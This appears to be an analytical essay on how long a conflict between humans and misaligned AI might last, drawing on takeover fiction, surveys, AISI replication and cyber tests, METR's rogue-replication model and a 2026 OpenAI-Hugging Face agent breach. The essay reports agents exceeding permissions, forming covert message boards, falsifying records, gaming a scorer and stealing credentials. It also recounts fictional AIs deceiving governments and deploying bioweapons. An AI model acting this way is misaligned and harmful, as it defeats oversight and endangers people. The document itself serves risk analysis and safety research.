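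*AI 2027* was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. It also includes an alternative in which developers slow down and humans stay in control. In the "race" ending, an AI called Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain, the fictional company that runs it, by September 2027. Researchers notice warning signs, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

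By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still unplug it, so it makes itself useful to politicians, companies and generals. The narrator says that month was probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The attack comes in mid-2030. As quoted in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, the AI silently infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

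In the scenario, humans lose control within about four months of Agent-4's plotting, and open violence starts about 30 months later. The delay gives the AI time to stop depending on humans. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. *AI 2027* therefore agrees with Steckler that human workers are hard to do without, but expects AI to replace them within a few years.

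*AI 2027* also describes a deal in 2028 between Agent-5 and its Chinese rival, which have different aims, to support each other against humans. One way they might enforce the deal is to design a new AI together, bind it to their agreement, and let it gradually replace them both. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the new AI in 30 per cent of its own infrastructure, as well as everything its rival has. This could solve the commitment problem between two AI systems, but only if they can build an AI that reliably keeps to a treaty. *AI 2027* acknowledges that nobody can do this today.

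Buterin's main objection in *My response to AI 2027* is that only the AI's side seems to benefit from rapid progress. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, he points out, yet leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are now. If humans had equally advanced medicine and defences, he argues, a biological attack would be far less certain to succeed. The objection is strong if people have trustworthy AI or can check the technology that an untrustworthy one gives them. In the scenario, however, Agent-5 runs much of the research and advises the government, so it could leave gaps in the defences it helped to design. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest if AI development is spread among many groups.

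In Clymer's scenario, an AI called U3 has rivals that grow stronger every day, so it can't wait until the economy no longer needs humans. In March 2026 it takes control of its developer's computers, then spreads to other countries' data centres and gathers the equivalent of 10,000 advanced chips in hidden sites. It replaces some rival systems with imitations that share its aims, but leaves others alone because they are too well defended. The human staff at its biotech companies believe they are looking for medical treatments. The laboratory work still takes months because many experiments need days to finish, however fast U3 thinks.

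In Clymer's story, before releasing its germs, U3 sends false intelligence to China and the United States and a forged order to an American warship. The two countries fight, and within two weeks they have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles. RAND's exercise makes part of this more believable, since its players thought a Chinese cyberattack would be an act of war. But U3 fails to turn the fighting into a full nuclear war, because officials become suspicious of how it started.

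The rest of the conflict is much less one-sided than in *AI 2027*. Russia surrenders in return for vaccines and crops that resist the germs. The United States and China then fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and search satellite images for U3's bases, many of which are decoys. U3 seems to be losing at first, but it wins because it can still make weapons, while human armies have lost the experts who could repair or replace theirs. By January 2027 only 3 per cent of humanity is alive.

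Clymer says that the story is not a prediction and that his guesses about the details are probably badly wrong. He found the ending hard to write because it seemed too easy to say that a superintelligence would find a way. One reader objected that so few survivors couldn't maintain the industry U3 depends on. In the story, U3 vaccinates chosen human allies in advance, they work in its hidden bases, and robots don't outnumber human workers until 2031. A small workforce would therefore have to keep chip plants, power supplies and weapons factories running for years after the rest of the economy has collapsed, which seems less plausible than the initial deception.

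The story in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses disease differently. An AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and for help with work the sick can no longer do. Sable gains strength from this dependence without first having to defeat human armies.

In these stories, an AI that people trust can prepare for years and then end the conflict quickly, while one that fears its rivals attacks early and has a harder fight. The stories fit the earlier argument about when an AI would choose to attack, but they don't independently confirm it, because the writers know the arguments and several of them know each other. Clymer, for example, thanks Kokotajlo for conversations that inspired his story.

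The plot also changes with the number of serious competitors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replaces the earlier scenario's single dominant American company with three, two of them only a month behind the leader, reflecting the companies' positions at the start of 2026. Alvin Ånestrand expects a more chaotic future than the one in *AI 2027*, and his *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) departs from that scenario in mid-2026.

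### Losing control without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through what people choose to say and watch. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and strikes or refusals to fight will lose much of their force.

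Each change could make the next one easier, without anyone breaking the law or using force. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from companies run almost entirely by AI. Those companies can pay for lobbying, and the government has more to lose by offending them than by ignoring voters. It might then remove rules that favour human workers, which would raise the companies' share of revenue further. A country that kept those rules might fall behind its competitors.

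People might resist before it was too late. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, and AI systems that really served their users could warn them and help them organise. Legal ownership might also keep some people rich and powerful without working. But legal rights are useful only while someone will enforce them, and if police forces and courts relied on AI, people could become unable to use the rights they still legally held.

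Gradual disempowerment could take decades and never involve a war, or it could end in a very short one. If people tried to take back control after armies, factories and communications no longer depended on them, they might have so little leverage that they would fail within days.

### What surveys have asked

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, and received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible.

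In the "Superintelligence" scenario, the closest to a quick single-winner outcome, one AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination. In another scenario, several AI systems seek influence and humans permanently lose theirs. The remaining choices were AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want, a war between humans that AI makes worse, deliberate misuse of AI, and "other scenarios".

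The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, while "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 per cent. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, but at least one person gave it 70 per cent or more. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

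About 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They may have come to expect slower progress, or they may have decided that some other catastrophe would happen first. The results are old, and the respondents came from organisations that already took AI risk seriously.

The survey assumes a catastrophe, which leaves out every future in which people notice a rogue AI and delete it, so it can't show whether researchers expect humans to win quickly. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, "quickly" describes how fast the AI becomes powerful, and an AI that became powerful in a week could still spend two years preparing to attack.

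Other surveys have asked how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Vincent Müller and Bostrom approached about 550 people between 2012 and 2014. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75 per cent chance within 30. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers. Their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and 60 per cent within 30 years.

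Those answers suggest that a takeoff is more likely to take years or decades than months, but they predate ChatGPT and the recent automation of AI research. People who reply to surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten article, points out that people who thought the whole subject was silly might not have bothered to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey.

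None of these surveys asked how long a conflict between humans and AI would last.

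## Tests and incidents in which AI systems took computing resources

War games and surveys record what people expect an AI to do. Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can carry out parts of a takeover. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the computers of two companies, though no one had asked them to. The incident is some of the first direct evidence of how long people take to notice and end such a seizure.

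### What planned tests measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models for the abilities they would need to copy themselves without human help. It divides the task into getting money and other resources, taking a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing that copy on new computers, and keeping it running. The success rate on these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

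The tests are separate exercises in controlled settings, and a real escape would require every step to work in turn, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that a model could escape in 60 per cent of attempts. In RepliBench, the version of the tests that AISI published in 2025, models could rent cloud servers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running, which is the step that matters most for how long a conflict would last.

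AISI has also built a simulated company network to test how many steps of a 32-step attack a model can complete by itself. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts. But the simulated company had no security staff to notice the intruder, change the passwords or disconnect a machine. The result shows that an AI can get into a weakly defended network, but not how long it could stay there.

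Those tests measure what models can do when told to. In July 2026, AISI ran cyber tests with live internet access and found that agents took 19 actions without permission, in ten of the 122 runs. At that rate, agents would take unsanctioned actions in about 800 of 10,000 similar runs.

Later results from a simulation are more worrying. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, attacked suppliers of open-source software while trying to solve difficult challenges. A "supply-chain attack" like this involves tampering with software that other people will install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per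 cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the public version would probably do this less often.

None of these tests measures whether an AI could keep what it took. An intruder needs only one way into a computer, but to stay there it has to survive every later attempt to remove it. Suppose an AI has captured 100 servers, and defenders have a 20 per cent chance each week of finding and cleaning each one. If the AI captured no more, it would have about 11 left after ten weeks. To keep 100, it would have to capture about 20 new ones every week while the defenders learned its methods.

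### Rogue copies that pay their own way

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how an AI might replace its losses for years. First, a model gets out of its developer's control, for example because someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Some copies then run without any human in charge. They earn money, honestly or by fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies, which earn more money. They spread across many small, hidden groups of computers to avoid being shut down. If this continues, the population may become large enough to do serious harm.

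METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents operating on a large scale. It estimated that they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for email scams that trick businesses into sending payments. With $300 million, they could rent about 17,000 advanced chips for a year at $2 an hour each. After consulting experts on whether authorities could stop the agents, METR concluded that the agents could probably hide most of their computers if they competently used known ways to stay anonymous.

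A long, low-level conflict would most clearly arise if police closed some of the hidden sites where copies of an AI were running and the surviving copies rented others. There would be no battles. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and their number grows by 20 per cent each month before authorities remove some. If authorities remove 10 per cent a month, there will be about 6,300 copies after two years. If they remove 25 per cent a month, the number will fall steadily, but about 80 copies will remain after two years.

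The model's weakest assumption is that the copies would keep earning money. Human criminals and security companies would adopt newer AI, while the rogue copies would struggle to train a successor. The copies' income would then fall while their computing bills did not. A rogue population might therefore grow mostly in its first year or two, then shrink to a nuisance that nobody can fully eliminate. METR's conclusion about hiding is also a judgement by experts, since nobody has tried to hunt down such a population.

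### From a message board to an attack

The events at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tested some of these steps by accident. OpenAI published a technical report on them on 26 August 2026, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined records from about 1,300 agents, largely with the help of AI models that sometimes made mistakes. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information.

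On 12 May, an agent in training needed a missing file. It left a note in an internal store that OpenAI's agents used to install software, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the store became an unsanctioned message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours around that time.

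Agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the store on 26 June. A security alert the next day led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept using the store so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and had a clean replacement running the next day. This erased the messages, but the people leading the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July with a model that had trained while the message board existed.

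**7 to 10 July.** OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. Some tasks were impossible. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. About 1,200 of them used it over the following days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. They didn't submit the codes, because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they spent the next few days organising large projects to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the scorer would have accepted the codes.

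The projects led the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents obtained private data from Hugging Face's systems. They first ran their own commands there eleven and a half hours later, and less than 13 hours after that they had administrator-level access to several groups of computers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which reached 41 of the machines that process data for Hugging Face's users. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

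**13 to 20 July.** Meanwhile, other agents were attacking OpenAI. On 13 July, they regained administrator control of the software store. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to gain the same control. That day, agents also gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's computers, read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and replaced part of the testing system with their own version.

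OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July and began stopping the tests. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. It learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and so realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Time to detection and time to containment

The table separates how long people took to notice each episode from how long they then took to stop it.

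| Episode | Agents' first success | People noticed | People stopped it | Time to notice | Time from noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 July | 2 weeks | Nearly 6 weeks |
| Control of the software store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | About 1 day | 8 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Probably 13 July | 13 July | About 2 days | Probably hours |
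| Renewed internet access and attack on OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | 19–20 July | 11 days | 6 hours to 1 day |

In May and June, OpenAI lost far more time after noticing what the agents were doing than before. Staff saw the activity but did not recognise that it was dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, count three times that OpenAI detected a problem and then dismissed it or failed to report it to the right people. Better alarms would have done little to shorten these episodes unless someone had also had the authority and willingness to stop the tests.

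The date Hugging Face noticed the attack is less certain. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's later, fuller account, adds that several security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. The agents did most of their damage over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes on any day.

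The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read the 956 secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine, created a new administrator account and took over part of the testing system. Five and a half hours was a slow response to agents that worked in parallel and shared whatever they found, though it would be reasonable against human intruders, who need to sleep and can try only a few ways in at once.

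Stopping the attack was also much quicker than finding every version of the model behind it. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version still running with little traffic. The company needed ten days from the first alert to find all these versions on its own computers, although nothing suggests that the last one was hiding. Finding copies that had deliberately spread to other people's computers would presumably take much longer.

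### Where the accounts disagree

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions in the attack over four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That period includes the agents' escape from OpenAI and their preparations on another company's computers. The agents did not get into Hugging Face's own systems until 11 July, so they were inside for less than two and a half days. Nearly half of the actions took place on 11 July.

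OpenAI dates the first entry on the new message board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date its first message to about 23:00. Both may be right, because Wijk and colleagues also report that the agent that started the board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries there. OpenAI may be counting an experiment that wasn't meant as a message. The accounts also differ on when the agents first ran commands on the outside computers they used as a base. It was 04:01 on 9 July according to Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, and 08:30 according to OpenAI.

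OpenAI has given slightly different dates for the July clean-up and for its first contact with Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, puts the clean-up on the 4th and the contact on the 16th. OpenAI's later report puts the clean-up on the 5th and 6th and the contact on the 17th. These differences hardly affect the times in the table.

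The accounts also differ on the number of attackers. Leech and Fraser say that 533 agents joined the attack. According to METR and Redwood, 533 agents had already been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent of them joined, and later arrivals brought the total to about 700.

### Whether the agents could hold what they took

The agents barely resisted when Hugging Face shut them out. Some noticed that their stolen credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. One told the others that this line of work was dead. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues describe, the agents treated the loss of access as a technical fault or the end of a task, not as a hostile act that they had to counter.

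Hugging Face was also lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven of the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably ended them. The attack was already fading a day and a half before Hugging Face contained it. The company might have needed longer to remove 700 agents that were still well organised.

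In other ways, the agents were hard to get rid of. OpenAI erased their message board in early July, and within three days they had built another. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive secret societies of agents, each of which grew from what the last had left behind. No agent had to survive for this to happen, because the model had learned during training that looking for other agents and for ways around its limits could be useful, and old files let later agents build on earlier work. A conflict with such a system could seem to end each time people deleted the running copies, and then start again.

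OpenAI could end any of these episodes at any time because the agents ran on its computers. Leech and Fraser estimate that the attack might have cost between $150,000 and $1 million at the prices ordinary customers pay for AI. OpenAI paid for it, whereas a rogue population like the one in METR's model would have to find the money itself. Hugging Face could only block the agents and repair the damage, and when it announced the attack, it didn't know which model was behind it.

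OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that the agents were its own. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had included a delay of the same length. The delay did little harm here, because the attack was over and nobody blamed a foreign government. But the agents had made no special effort to disguise where they came from, and the two companies were willing to share information. Two hostile countries might take much longer to agree on who was responsible, or never agree.

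Hugging Face's experience also supports the players in that exercise who wanted defensive AI. Its AI-assisted monitoring raised the first alarm, and AI models helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models at first refused to help, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. In a fast conflict, defenders who hadn't prepared such a model could lose time. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that ordinary weaknesses do more harm to defenders when attacks move at machine speed.

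### Agents that stayed unnoticed for months

Agents have occupied other people's systems for much longer when nobody noticed them. CBS News reports that researchers found OpenAI agents using an obscure German wiki as a message board, with about 18,000 messages. The agents had started the board in May, more than three months before the researchers found it. At one point, agents pretended to be an administrator of the site. There are also unconfirmed reports of similar groups dating back to December 2025.

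Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the tests back to April, so the public heard of them up to about three months later. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up message boards. These cases show that agents can go unnoticed for months. Hiding is easy on a wiki that hardly anyone reads, but such a wiki would be of little use in a war, and the cases provide no evidence that agents can survive once someone tries to remove them.

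### How close this came to a takeover

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she expected to find a handful of agents that had stolen some answers, but the investigation changed her mind. Besides the scale, she was struck that agents risked their own tasks to help the group and went to great lengths to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators read contained a command that the agent had only pretended to run. Six months earlier, the known cases had mostly involved a single agent cheating on a single test. Cotra writes that, compared with those cases, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

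She expects that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", running on an AI company's own computers without the company knowing, but she doesn't predict a takeover in that time. The agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, then gradually gain control of the company, as in the scenario Steckler quotes from her.

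On this path, the agents would never need to hold stolen computers against determined opposition, because the company would keep giving them computing power voluntarily. The hidden stage might last months or years, and the open conflict might be very short, much as in *AI 2027*. The agents might not be able to take the last step to military force, however. One reader of Cotra's essay listed possible means, including robots, germs and nuclear weapons, and thought most would be out of reach in the next six months.

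OpenAI interprets the attack more mildly, as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that happened to combine impossible tasks, a model trained to be extremely persistent and messages from other agents. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the model's full abilities. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to attack computers outside its task fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this interpretation, but some of its evidence is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

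Others doubt that the agents were rebelling. Before the detailed reports came out, Fortune (2026) described the attack as the work of an AI that was just completing a task. One of Cotra's readers suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to finish their work, and that they shared information and deceived the scorer because this helped. Leech and Fraser reply that the agents understood their orders, knew that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway, and that none of them reported it to a human.

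Both descriptions can be true, and the length of a conflict depends on which better predicts what agents will do next. An agent that only wants to pass a test will probably stop when the test ends. Most of the agents' behavior fits this description. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, and Leech and Fraser report that about two-thirds of new attackers had a general interest in gaining access to computers and credentials. If training strengthens those tendencies, later agents may have reasons to keep the resources they take.

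Cotra's figure of 50 per cent is an impression, and nobody has a scale to check it against. The agents went far beyond earlier cases in cooperation and deception, but made no comparable progress towards earning money, supporting themselves on computers their developer did not control, or defending those computers against people who wanted them back. METR's long conflict would require all of these abilities, although Cotra's path through an AI company would not.

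The agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. They crashed a server that OpenAI's staff relied on, and they discussed their plans in something close to plain English. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had worried about human investigators. Agents that try to stay hidden would therefore probably take longer to detect than the times in the table suggest.
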